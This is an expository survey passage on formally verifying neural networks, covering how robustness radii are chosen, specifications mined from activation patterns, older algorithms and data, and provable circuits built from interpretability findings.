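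The choice of radius affected the trained networks. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the MNIST network at other radii, it stayed accurate up to 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Some of their smaller networks failed to learn when trained against strong attacks and gave every image the same label. Such a network is useless, even though it is locally robust everywhere at any radius.

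*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an attempt to repeat the MNIST training at radii from 0.1 to 1.0, which did not succeed above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because changes of that size are clearly visible. But a digit can be visibly changed and still be readable. If ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, a change of 0.4 leaves ink at 0.6 or more and paper at 0.4 or less, so a program could restore the digit by rounding every pixel. Rounding would be imperfect on real digits, which have some grey edges, but the failure above 0.3 probably reflects the limits of the training method more than those of human eyesight.

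Later researchers had a simpler reason to use the same numbers. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST to compare its results with those of other published models, not for any reason to do with cameras or readers.

Verification researchers also adopted the shape of the box. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, surveyed 39 works on proving robustness and attribute the popularity of the maximum norm, which defines this shape, to its match with the ε in Goodfellow's attack. They warn that one can learn little about a network's real robustness from a very small radius, and that the network may reasonably change its answer within a very large one. They do not give a method for choosing the right value in between.

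### Radii in the verification competition

VNN-COMP has no standard radius. Under the 2025 rules, each test case has its own radius ε. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 100 MNIST images, each of which may have a different radius. Whoever proposes the benchmark chooses the radii.

VNN-COMP's rules give proposers reasons to choose radii that suit the tools. The time limits within one benchmark may total no more than six hours, which leaves 3.6 minutes per image if there are 100. A benchmark then enters the regular track only if at least half of the competing teams vote for it. A radius at which every image fails immediately, or at which the crudest estimate proves every image robust, would not separate good verifiers from bad ones. A useful contest radius is therefore difficult but manageable for current tools, and it may change as the tools improve. According to the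 VNN-COMP website, tool developers vote on the benchmarks again in the 2026 edition.

Specification languages don't fix the radius either. Cordeiro and colleagues present a robustness property for MNIST in two of them. The version for the CAISAR platform sets the radius ε to 0.01, a thirtieth of the customary value, and the version in the Vehicle language declares ε without assigning it a value.

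### Five points at five radii

Besides their ten properties for ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one of its networks. They picked five arbitrary input points and tried radii of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 around each. The network was robust at all five radii around three of the points, and at 0.025 but not 0.05 around the other two.

Larger boxes generally took longer to verify. For one of the robust points, Reluplex took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Finding a counterexample could be quicker than proving robustness. At one of the weaker points, Reluplex found a counterexample in 24 seconds at 0.05 but took about ten minutes to prove robustness at 0.025.

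Katz and colleagues conclude that robustness differs from point to point and that acceptable thresholds "will thus need to be set individually", but they do not explain how to set them. They do show how to find the largest radius at which a property holds, by repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie. Seven queries would locate a radius between 0 and 0.1 to within 0.001. This search measures the network's existing robustness and does not determine how robust the network ought to be.

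A single radius is also difficult to apply to the aircraft network, because its five inputs have different units. If the radius refers to the rescaled values that the network receives, with the full range of each quantity about 1 wide, then 0.1 corresponds to roughly 6,000 ft of distance, 36 degrees of direction and 110 ft/s of ownship speed, all at once. An intruder 36 degrees further to the left may well call for a different turn, so a counterexample at that radius need not be a fault. An image's pixels all share one unit, which makes a single radius look more natural than it is.

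A proof of robustness around five chosen points doesn't cover the rest of the input range. Katz and colleagues therefore also define global robustness, which covers every pair of inputs that lie close together. It has to limit the change in scores rather than require identical labels, because any network that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and two almost identical inputs on either side of it get different labels. Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

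### Inside and outside the box

Local robustness assumes that the original label is correct for every picture in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly describe training on altered pictures as learning from a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points", but the copied label can be wrong even at a radius of 8/255.

Suppose a night-time photograph shows a pedestrian in dark clothes on a dark road. The pedestrian's pixels have a brightness of 76 and the road's have 64. Darkening the pedestrian by six steps and brightening the road by six gives a uniform grey of 70, in which nobody can see a person. This picture lies inside the box, so the property requires the network to classify it as "pedestrian". But it also lies within six steps of a photograph of the empty road, so the property requires the network to classify it as "no pedestrian" too, and no network can do both.

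The same reasoning gives an upper limit for any radius. If two pictures with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, the picture halfway between them lies in both boxes. Two MNIST digits usually differ by nearly 1 in at least one pixel, so the limit there is close to 0.5. Mądry and colleagues make a related point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. They note that anyone who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into uniform grey. The customary MNIST radius of 0.3 is below this limit. For low-contrast photographs, the limit can be below 8/255, as in the pedestrian example.

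A network can score well on a robustness test even when the radius is large enough to change what an image appears to show. Mądry and colleagues also attacked their MNIST network with changes measured by Euclidean distance, and its accuracy was still quite good at a distance of 4.5. They noted that changes of that size could confuse even a human. The test counts the original label as correct, so a network gets credit for keeping it even where a person could reasonably choose another.

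The box also leaves out many changes that people barely notice. If a picture with a sharp edge between black and white shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1. The shifted picture is then at distance 1 from the original, the largest distance possible, although it shows the same thing.

Real attackers have little reason to keep every pixel change within a limit such as 8/255. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or put a sticker on it, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The limit matters only to an attacker who can alter the image data and fears that someone will inspect it. Meng and colleagues distinguish local patterns, such as stickers, from changes spread over the whole image and restrict their survey to the latter. A proof against one local pattern does not carry over to another, and a verifier can do little without knowing a pattern's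 shape, size and position.

### The case for keeping the customary numbers

Despite these faults, a shared radius lets researchers compare results. If one group tests at 6/255 and another at 10/255, nobody can tell from the results whose network is more robust. The convention solves this even if 8/255 is no better than 7/255 or 9/255. Researchers can also compare a new training method with years of earlier results without repeating the experiments.

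The property is also easy to state, because writing it takes only a labelled image and a radius, with no knowledge of roads, medicine or handwriting. The closed-loop property for ACAS Xu, in contrast, required a model of how two aircraft move.

A small radius is also a reasonable minimum test. If a classifier changes its answer because of differences that a camera would not record, it has a defect, whatever its intended use. This argument is strongest at 1/255 and weakens as the radius grows. At 8/255 a counterexample is still worth examining, but someone has to check that the altered picture shows the same thing as the original. A proof at 8/255 covers only pictures within that radius of the original, and a new photograph of the same object may lie far outside it.

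Reporting the largest proved radius for each picture would give readers more information than a verdict at one fixed radius. The linear classifier above would count as robust up to 0.03, and readers could decide whether that is enough. This would take more computation, since each picture would need several queries.

### Limits taken from people and from the weather

Researchers could instead measure what people can recognise. They could show observers increasingly distorted pictures, record where their answers begin to change, and require the network to be right up to that point. This would replace a custom with evidence, but someone would still have to decide what to measure. People usually notice a distortion well before it makes them misread the picture. Goodfellow's justification of 0.25 relies on readability, while *Attacking the Madry Defense Model* relies on visibility, and the two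 criteria could lead to very different radii.

The measured limit would also depend on the picture, the viewing time and the kind of distortion, so one could infer little about fog from a limit measured for blur. The worst picture in the box may be one that no observer has seen.

Another option is to describe a change that actually happens. A simple model of fog mixes every pixel x with white:

x_t = (1 − t)·x + t

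where t runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (completely white). At t = 0.1 a black pixel rises to 0.1, more than three times the customary 8/255. A box large enough to contain this light fog would also contain every other pattern of changes up to 0.1, including many that no weather produces. The fog property covers only the pictures along a single line, and since the formula is linear in t, engineers can place it in front of the network as one more layer. Rotation by up to, say, five degrees works in a similar way, except that pixel values depend on the angle in a more complicated manner, which makes them harder for a verifier to bound.

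Drivers and engineers can discuss a limit of five degrees more easily than one of 8/255. But uniform fog is a crude model, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and somebody still has to choose the largest t. Meng and colleagues mention weather and noise but set them aside because they see no difference between these and adversarial changes for formal analysis. The logical form is the same, but the precondition covers a different set of images, so the proof excludes a different harm.

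### A second network as the definition

All of these properties depend on a picture that someone has already labelled. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose a way to cover pictures that nobody has seen. They train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and write the property for the driving network f as

g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

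Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. Developers could train one themselves or take it from a public collection, and regulators might supply reference versions. A verifier then treats both networks as one large problem. The researchers built a prototype by extending Marabou, an existing verifier.

Errors in g become errors in the property. If g misses a stop sign behind a branch, the property does not require f to brake there. If g detects a stop sign in random noise, the verifier may return that noise as a counterexample, even though f correctly did not brake. If both networks were trained on the same pictures, they may miss the same signs, and the proof will still succeed. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, and preferably using a different architecture.

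They tested the idea on MNIST and on ten types of German traffic signs, using small networks and shrinking the traffic sign images to 16 × 16 pixels. One of their properties required the main network to answer with a given class whenever the specification network detected that class. The verifier found counterexamples for every MNIST network, except in one case where it ran out of time. It proved the property for all the traffic sign networks.

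The second result is surprisingly good because the property covered every possible input, including noise, and the researchers had done nothing in training to make it hold. They suspect the low resolution is responsible. The property could also be vacuously true, since a detector that never answers "yes" makes it true for any main network. Such a detector is right 90% of the time if the ten types are equally common. Xie and colleagues do not report how accurate their specification networks were.

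In another experiment, Xie and colleagues tried to keep noise out of the counterexamples by using an autoencoder as the specification network. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does so poorly for pictures unlike its training data. The property applied only to pictures that the autoencoder reproduced to within ε. Without this condition, the counterexamples for MNIST were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The researchers found the pictures obtained with the condition far more meaningful.

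The condition also needs a radius, here for the autoencoder's error, and they tried ten values from 0.05 to 0.14 in the maximum norm. The condition is described as ensuring that the network classifies familiar pictures correctly and with high confidence, but the formula requires only high confidence whenever the network answers with a given class. It doesn't check that the answer is right, so a network that confidently reads a 7 as a 1 satisfies it.

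## Specifications mined from activations and from older algorithms

Xie and colleagues trained a second network to recognise stop signs because nobody could write the definition by hand. Other researchers use specification mining, in which an algorithm derives candidate properties from data, programs or a trained network. A property mined from a network may encode the network's mistakes, and one mined from an older program may rule out behaviour better than that program's.

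### Mining in ordinary software

Most ordinary programs also lack a written specification. Daikon, a tool that Ernst and colleagues introduced in 1999, runs a program on test cases, records the values of its variables and reports relations that held in every run, such as "x is never negative". In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus looked at program behaviour for rules about the order of operations, such as opening a connection before sending data. Someone then has to check the rules that either method proposes.

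A verifier can prove that a program satisfies a property, but people need information from outside the program to decide whether the property is wanted. Suppose a sorting program wrongly drops repeated items. A miner that observes only this program will infer the property "the output contains no repeated items", and a verifier can prove it for every input, even though a sorted list should keep all its items. The miner will never infer the property people want, "the output contains the same items as the input", because the program violates it.

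### Patterns of neurons that are on or off

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) mine specifications from the network itself in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. They fix a postcondition, such as "the network outputs class 1", and search for preconditions that guarantee it. They build these preconditions from activation patterns, which specify whether neurons are on or off. A ReLU neuron is on if its output is above zero. A pattern may leave some neurons unspecified, and an input follows the pattern if it puts all the other neurons in their specified states.

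Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and four neurons in two layers, here called A to D:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
B = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
C = max(0, 0.5A − 0.2B)
D = max(0, 0.1B − 0.5A)

The network answers "class 1" if C is greater than D. Five inputs give these values:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A | B | C | D | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
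| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.2 | No |

Gopinath and colleagues train a decision tree to predict the network's output from the on/off states in one layer. In the first layer, the tree yields no rule for when A and B are both on, because the output then varies. But A is on and B is off for the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1), and both are class 1. This gives the candidate property "if A is on and B is off, the network outputs class 1". The property holds for every input, because when A is on and B is zero, C equals 0.5A, which is positive, and D is zero.

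This pattern is an input property. It fixes the on/off state of certain neurons and of every neuron that feeds into them, so it can be written as linear constraints on the inputs, here x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Input properties are easy to read but often cover very few inputs. A layer property constrains only the neurons in one layer and can combine many of the regions that input properties describe. "C is on and D is off" is a layer property that covers all three class 1 inputs in the table. But it nearly repeats the network's final comparison, and the researchers warn that a layer too near the output gives uninteresting properties.

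### Mining the aircraft network

Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using 384,221 labelled inputs. One pattern in the fifth hidden layer covered 109,417 inputs for which the network advised "clear of conflict". They had to strengthen the pattern twice, by constraining more neurons, before Reluplex could prove it, so the proved version may cover fewer inputs.

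They used this pattern as an intermediate step in proofs of properties that people had written. To prove that P implies Q, they showed that every input satisfying P follows the pattern and that every input following the pattern satisfies Q. One of these properties requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower, as in φ1 and φ2. Reluplex needed about 31 minutes to prove it directly and 7 minutes with the pattern. On another property, Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours. When the work was split up along mined patterns, the longest job took 2 hours and 10 minutes. An intermediate step in a proof only has to be true, so the pattern can serve as one even if nobody would want it as a requirement.

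The researchers also tried to find new properties that people might want. They converted patterns into limits on distance, angle and speed, and showed these to domain experts, who confirmed them. In one such property, the network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 ft away, to the left and somewhat behind, within certain limits on heading and speed. In another, both speeds are irrelevant at one distance and pair of angles. Some of the patterns behind these limits were not proved within 12 hours, so the experts' approval does not mean that a property was proved.

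A third example requires a strong left turn and gives the intruder's direction as −0.314 ≤ θ ≤ −3.14. No angle satisfies both limits, so the property as printed is vacuous. The limits are probably reversed, an error that is easy to miss in a machine-generated list.

### Activation patterns with a tolerance

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) begin with a weakness of local robustness. They show a test image of a handwritten 1, its closest training image, and an altered copy of the training image that the network classifies as an 8. The altered copy is 0.2 away from the training image in the maximum norm, and the test image is much further away. A box around the training image large enough to include the test image would also include the altered copy, so a proof that the network is robust throughout the box would fail.

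They found the same problem across MNIST. In each class, even the two closest images are much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 VNN-COMP benchmarks. They report that verified boxes around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

Their alternative is to use an activation pattern as the precondition, which they mine as follows:

1. They take all training images with one label and run the network on each.
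2. For every neuron, they count the images for which it is on.
3. They choose a tolerance δ above 0.5. If a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be on. If it is on for at most 1 − δ of them, the pattern requires it to be off. All other neurons stay free.
4. They use the verifier Marabou to search for an input that follows the pattern but gets a different label.

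In the four-neuron network, suppose the three class 1 answers are correct. For these inputs, A and C are always on, D is always off, and B is on only for (1, 0). With δ = 1, the pattern is "A on, C on, D off", and all three inputs follow it. With δ = 0.6, the pattern also requires B to be off, because B is off for two of the three inputs. The input (1, 0) no longer follows this pattern. A lower δ fixes more neurons, which makes the pattern stricter.

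The formal definition asks for a pattern that at least a share δ of the training images follow as a whole. The mining procedure applies δ to each neuron separately, and the researchers call it approximate. The difference is large when there are many neurons, because an image drops out if any one of them is in the wrong state. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 MNIST test images:

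| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The often-quoted coverage of 84% is for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, where 959 of 1,135 test images follow the pattern. Across all ten digits, coverage is 78%. Geng and colleagues proved that every possible image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1. At δ = 1, the patterns were so loose that the researchers could construct inputs that followed the patterns of any two digits at once. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

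They call the proved pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But checking whether a new image follows the pattern requires running the network, which gives the answer anyway, so the proof adds little for a single image. The evidence that the answer is correct is more useful. At δ = 0.99, 7,815 of the 7,839 matches in the table, or 99.7%, were with the right digit. This evidence is independent because the test images played no part in the mining.

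Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with boxes. They took seven MNIST images for which verifiers had found counterexamples and required the correct label only for images that both lie in the box and follow the pattern. With δ = 0.99, they proved this for all seven at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used a stricter pattern, with δ = 0.9, and checked only one wrong label per image. They succeeded for three of seven images at a radius of 0.12, ten times the original radius.

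The new precondition excludes the old counterexamples, but they are still in the boxes and the networks still get them wrong, so the networks are no more robust than before. The researchers present the exclusion as an advantage because the property focuses on realistic inputs instead of attacks, but a property meant to protect against an attacker needs to cover the excluded inputs.

### Fewer neurons and larger regions

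A pattern that fixes fewer neurons covers more inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, therefore look for minimal patterns, in which freeing any further neuron would make the proof fail. Their basic algorithm starts with the mined pattern, frees one neuron and calls the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. It then repeats the test on the next neuron.

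In the small example, the strict pattern is "A on, B off, C on, D off". If the algorithm tries the neurons in alphabetical order, it frees A and B, has to keep C, and frees D, which gives "C on". This is enough because C is on only if 0.5A exceeds 0.2B, and then D must be zero. If the algorithm starts with C and D, it frees both and must keep A and B, which gives "A on, B off". Both patterns are minimal, but "C on" covers all three class 1 inputs, while "A on, B off" covers only two.

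The algorithm needs up to one verifier call per neuron, which is slow for large networks. A faster version frees random groups of neurons at once. Another method uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons matter, and calls the verifier only at the end. This method produced patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier, but they could not be proved because the network is too large for current verifiers.

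For ACAS Xu, the follow-up shows how much of the "weak left" region different preconditions cover in a head-on encounter:

| Precondition | Share of the region |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Separate patterns for the three points | 7.64% |
| One common pattern for the three points | 10.61% |
| Pattern mined from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with redundant neurons freed | 32.43% |

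The best pattern covers nearly eight times as much of the region as the boxes do, but leaves two thirds of it without a guarantee. The region consists of the situations in which the network advises "weak left", so higher coverage is not evidence that this advice is right.

### True descriptions of mistakes

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a handwritten 1 that their network classifies as a 2. Their method, run on this image, found a region of similar images that the network also classifies as 2. This property describes the network correctly, but if it were made a requirement, every future version would have to repeat the mistake. The researchers use it for debugging. Developers can draw more images from the region, look for the cause of the error and retrain the network on those images.

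The mining method of Geng and colleagues partly protects against this because it groups images by their given labels, not by the network's predictions. Suppose the network misclassifies (1, 0), which belongs to class 2, as class 1. The remaining class 1 inputs, (0, −1) and (1, −1), give the pattern "A on, B off, C on, D off", which (1, 0) does not follow. But the search for a minimal pattern can undo this protection. It frees neurons as long as the network's prediction stays the same, and the resulting pattern, "C on", includes (1, 0) again. The proof succeeds even though the larger region now contains a misclassified input.

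Labels can also be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows their verified pattern for 1 but is labelled 7. They attribute the mismatch to the data, arguing that some images with different labels look alike to people as well as to the network. They may be right about this image, but someone has to look at it to decide, because the proof can't settle the question.

When a formal proof would take too much computation, Gopinath and colleagues suggest testing patterns on data held out from the mining. They did this for a larger MNIST network whose early layers contained patterns that predicted the final answer. They kept patterns that were right for at least 98% of the matching images in a validation set of 5,000. If an image followed one of these patterns, they skipped the rest of the network. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy on a separate test set from 99.43%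 to 99.03%, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97.

### Rules from older algorithms

An activation pattern refers to the neurons of one particular network, so it loses its meaning after retraining. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead mine specifications from the older algorithms that a network is meant to replace. Their method, SpecTRA, assumes that years of testing and use have made these algorithms a reasonable guide to correct behaviour.

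One of their applications is video streaming. A player downloads a video in 4-second chunks and picks one of six bitrates for each, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download, and if the download takes too long, the buffer of stored video runs out and playback stops. Pensieve is a neural network that picks the bitrate. The older algorithms are a buffer-based one, which chooses based on how much video is stored, and model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead.

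SpecTRA needs only recordings of the older algorithms' decisions. It divides the range of each input into 100 equal parts and keeps the cells in which both algorithms have enough recorded decisions. It then discards cells in which the two algorithms together used all six bitrates, since these would not restrict the output. It groups the remaining neighbouring cells and draws the smallest box around each group. The box becomes the precondition, and the bitrates that either algorithm chose there become the permitted outputs.

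This method produced 30 rules for video in under 30 seconds. One rule requires the player to choose 300 or 750 kbps if it has 4 to 5 seconds of video left and each of the last three downloads took several seconds. The rule agrees with common sense, and the researchers use such agreement as one argument for the method. Other rules look strange on their own. One permits 300, 750, 1,200 and 4,300 kbps when the buffer is nearly empty, but forbids 1,850 and 2,850. But the rules apply jointly, and another rule with a broader precondition forbids 4,300 in that case. A developer would therefore have to read the whole set to find out what it allows.

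The second application is congestion control, which decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. The neural network is Aurora, and the older algorithms are BBR and Cubic. SpecTRA produced a single rule, which requires the sending rate to go up or down but not stay the same. This rule is very weak, because a neural network that always lowers its rate satisfies it. Chaudhary and colleagues open their paper with a known fault of this kind in Aurora, which kept lowering its rate to the minimum in some good network conditions.

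The researchers validated the rules on recordings that were not used to mine them. Support is the share of recorded situations to which at least one rule applies. Confidence is the share of those situations in which the decision satisfied every applicable rule.

| Decision-maker | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 96% | 100% |
| MPC | 59% | 87% |
| Pensieve, three sizes | 13–26% | 97–99% |
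| BBR | 74% | 81% |
| Cubic | 79% | 79% |
| Aurora, three versions | 96–100% | 100% |

Rules that experts had written for video streaming applied to only 1% of the buffer-based algorithm's decisions and 7% of MPC's, so SpecTRA's mined rules cover far more. But MPC breaks the mined rules in 13% of the situations they cover, while the Pensieve networks break them in only 1 to 3%. This is odd, because MPC is supposed to be a trustworthy source for the rules. One likely reason is that the boxes include cells for which SpecTRA had few or no recordings of what MPC does.

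Pensieve did much worse under the verifier α,β-CROWN than on the recordings. For the smallest version, the verifier proved 5 of the 30 rules, found counterexamples to 20 and ran out of time on 5. For the largest, it proved 1 and refuted 28. The verifier also searches input combinations that rarely or never occur in the recordings.

### Rules that forbid an improvement

Some of these counterexamples are real faults. In one, the player had a single chunk left and the last download had been slow, yet the largest Pensieve network chose 4,300 kbps, which is likely to stop playback. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 300 kbps.

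Other counterexamples may be good decisions. SpecTRA's video rules use only the buffer and the last three download times, while Pensieve also receives the measured connection speed. Suppose the buffer holds 4.5 seconds and the last chunk took 2.8 seconds to download. If that chunk was at the highest quality, it contained 4 × 4,300 = 17,200 kilobits, so the connection delivered about 6,100 kbps. At that speed, the next chunk would arrive in 0.8 seconds at 1,200 kbps, well before the buffer is empty. If the two earlier downloads were slow enough, the rule quoted above still limits the player to 750 kbps, so a network that uses the measured speed to choose 1,200 kbps breaks the rule.

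Chaudhary and colleagues anticipate this. They describe the mined rules as "guidance rather than strict requirements" and write that a network should copy some behaviour of the older algorithms and avoid the rest, so that it can exceed their performance. They also mine rules from two algorithms and accept what either would choose, which keeps a quirk of one from becoming a requirement. This helps only where the two differ. If both are too cautious in the same situation, the rule will be too. And if the rules are only guidance, someone has to judge each counterexample, as with φ2 and φ8.

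### Rules from recorded outcomes

Many tasks have no trusted older algorithm. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead mines rules from labelled data, such as records of how fast a connection actually was. It trains a decision tree to predict the label from the inputs. Each path through the tree ends in a box of similar cases, and the box becomes a rule's precondition. The rule then requires the most common label in the box for classification, or a value within one standard deviation of the average for numerical predictions.

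They score the rules on held-out data. Precision is the share of covered cases in which the recorded outcome agrees with the rules. Recall falls as more cases lie outside every rule, and the F1 score combines precision and recall. In the results below, "grid" means dividing the input range into equal cells, and "clustering" means grouping similar inputs without using their labels.

| Task | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
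|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection speed (4 inputs) | Written by people | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| | Grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| | Clustering | 69.6% | 99.9% | 82.1% |
| | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 100.0% | 83.6% |
| Detecting network intrusions (78 inputs) | Clustering | 89.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| | AutoSpec | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Choosing a radio beam (4,096 inputs) | Clustering | 38.1% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
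| | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100.0% | 60.4% |

Jin and colleagues report that AutoSpec's F1 score is on average 68% higher than that of the next best method. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the radio beam task, where the rules contradict the recorded outcome in more than half the cases. For connection speed, the simple grid scores higher than AutoSpec.

The human rules for connection speed cover fewer cases than AutoSpec's but are right more often. One human rule, for instance, is that a steadily rising speed will keep rising. AutoSpec's rules cover almost every case but disagree with 28% of the recorded speeds, so a network that predicted every speed perfectly would break them that often. For a specification, the human rules' 90% precision may matter more than AutoSpec's higher F1 score.

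Jin and colleagues also give each rule a statistical guarantee. With N data points and a permitted failure chance q, they subtract a margin of

√(ln(1/q) / 2N)

from the rule's measured accuracy. For 50,000 points and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points. But their measure of accuracy counts every point outside the rule's box as correct. Suppose a box contains 100 of the 50,000 points and the rule is wrong about all of them. Its error rate is 100/50,000, or 0.2%, so it receives a guarantee of more than 99% accuracy. The formula also assumes a rule chosen independently of the data, whereas AutoSpec derives the rule and measures its accuracy on the same points.

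This explains why nearly all rules pass when the researchers check the guarantee on new data. In the radio beam task, 99.6% of the clustering rules pass, although their precision is 38%. Precision is better evidence because it counts only the cases that the rules cover.

The researchers acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false rules, and that the guarantees may fail if conditions change after the data is collected. They suggest keeping only the rules that score well, and point out that experts make mistakes too. When they used mined rules to check a small network that predicts connection speed, the verifier found a case where the network predicted a sharp fall after the speed had risen steadily. The human rule about rising speeds identifies the same fault, which in this case gives a reason to trust the mined rule beyond the data that produced it.

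## Provable claims built from interpretability findings

The rules that Jin and colleagues mined from data link inputs to outputs without explaining how a network gets from one to the other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that explanation by working backwards from a trained network's weights to an algorithm that people can follow. A typical finding is that one part of the network, called a circuit, produces a particular behaviour.

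An interpretability finding can contribute to a proof in two ways. It can supply the property to be proved, as when a verifier checks whether a circuit identified in the network reproduces the network's output. It can also reduce the computation needed to prove a property that people chose for other reasons, such as a minimum accuracy. Researchers have done both, mostly with very small networks.

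### What a claim about a circuit leaves open

Researchers usually support a claim about a circuit with tests on sample inputs. They run the network normally, then run it again with substitute values for every component outside the circuit, a step known as patching. If the two outputs are close, they conclude that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a slight change to an input can make the two outputs diverge.

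The four-neuron network used earlier to explain activation patterns shows what a researcher must settle before proving a claim. Its score for class 1 is C = max(0, 0.5A − 0.2B), where A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₁ + x₂). Suppose a researcher claims that A and C form a circuit for this score and that B does not matter. The claim passes when tested on the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1), because B is already zero for both and setting it to zero changes nothing.

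To turn the claim into a property, the researcher has to choose an input region, a substitute for B and a tolerated difference in the score. If the region is all inputs within 0.1 of (1, −1), the substitute is zero and the tolerance is 0.05, the property holds, because B is at most 0.2 in this region and replacing it with zero changes the score by at most 0.04. With a radius of 0.2, the difference can reach 0.08 and the property fails. It also fails if the substitute is B's average over the three class 1 inputs, which is 1/3, because the score is off by 0.067 at (1, −1) itself.

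Checking claims about intermediate steps also requires choosing how to round any continuous values. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) examines a small network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. According to an earlier analysis, the network turns the numbers into sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them with the angle-sum formulas, and picks the answer with the highest total. The researchers had to round these continuous intermediate values before they could meaningfully compare the network's steps with the claimed ones.

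### Two guarantees for circuits

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let f_C(x | α) be the output when only the circuit C computes normally and all other components have the values α. A circuit is input-robust if

|f_C(z | α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where Z consists of boxes of radius ε around a few chosen inputs, and α is fixed. The experiments use zero for α. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen input x,

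|f_C(x | α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some z in Z produces

Here x stays fixed, while the other components take the values they would have for a nearby input. This addresses a common criticism of substituting zero, that the components may never be zero in normal use.

Both properties compare two computations, so the researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network before they run the verifier. For input robustness, the network and the circuit receive the same input, and the verifier searches the box for an input at which their scores differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the full network receives an input z from anywhere in the box and passes the values of its non-circuit components to the circuit, which receives x. The verifier then compares the circuit's score with the network's normal score for x.

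The researchers find a circuit by removing components from the whole network one at a time, starting with the last layers, much as Geng and colleagues freed neurons from activation patterns. The conventional version checks each removal only on the chosen images. The provable version checks it with α,β-CROWN, limiting the main search to 45 seconds per query.

### How provable circuits compare with sampled ones

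Hadad and colleagues tried both versions on networks for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, German traffic signs and TaxiNet, a task in which a network calculates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. They built at least 100 circuits per network and version, each for three images that the network handled correctly. The components are neurons for MNIST and filters, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, for the others. The results for input robustness were:

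| Network | Components | ε | δ | Average size, sampled / provable | Sampled circuits that are robust | Average time, sampled / provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

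All the provable circuits are robust by construction, because the method rejects every removal that the verifier cannot prove safe. It is more informative that robustness requires so few extra components, between 0.7 and 3.3 on average. Size alone does not make a circuit robust. In one traffic sign example, a sampled circuit with 35 filters was not robust, although a provable one with 26 was.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling. The sampled version checks only three unaltered images and keeps removing components as long as the scores for those images stay within δ, which can leave almost no margin for changes to the input. Testing on altered or attacked copies as well would probably have produced more robust circuits with little extra computation, though without a proof.

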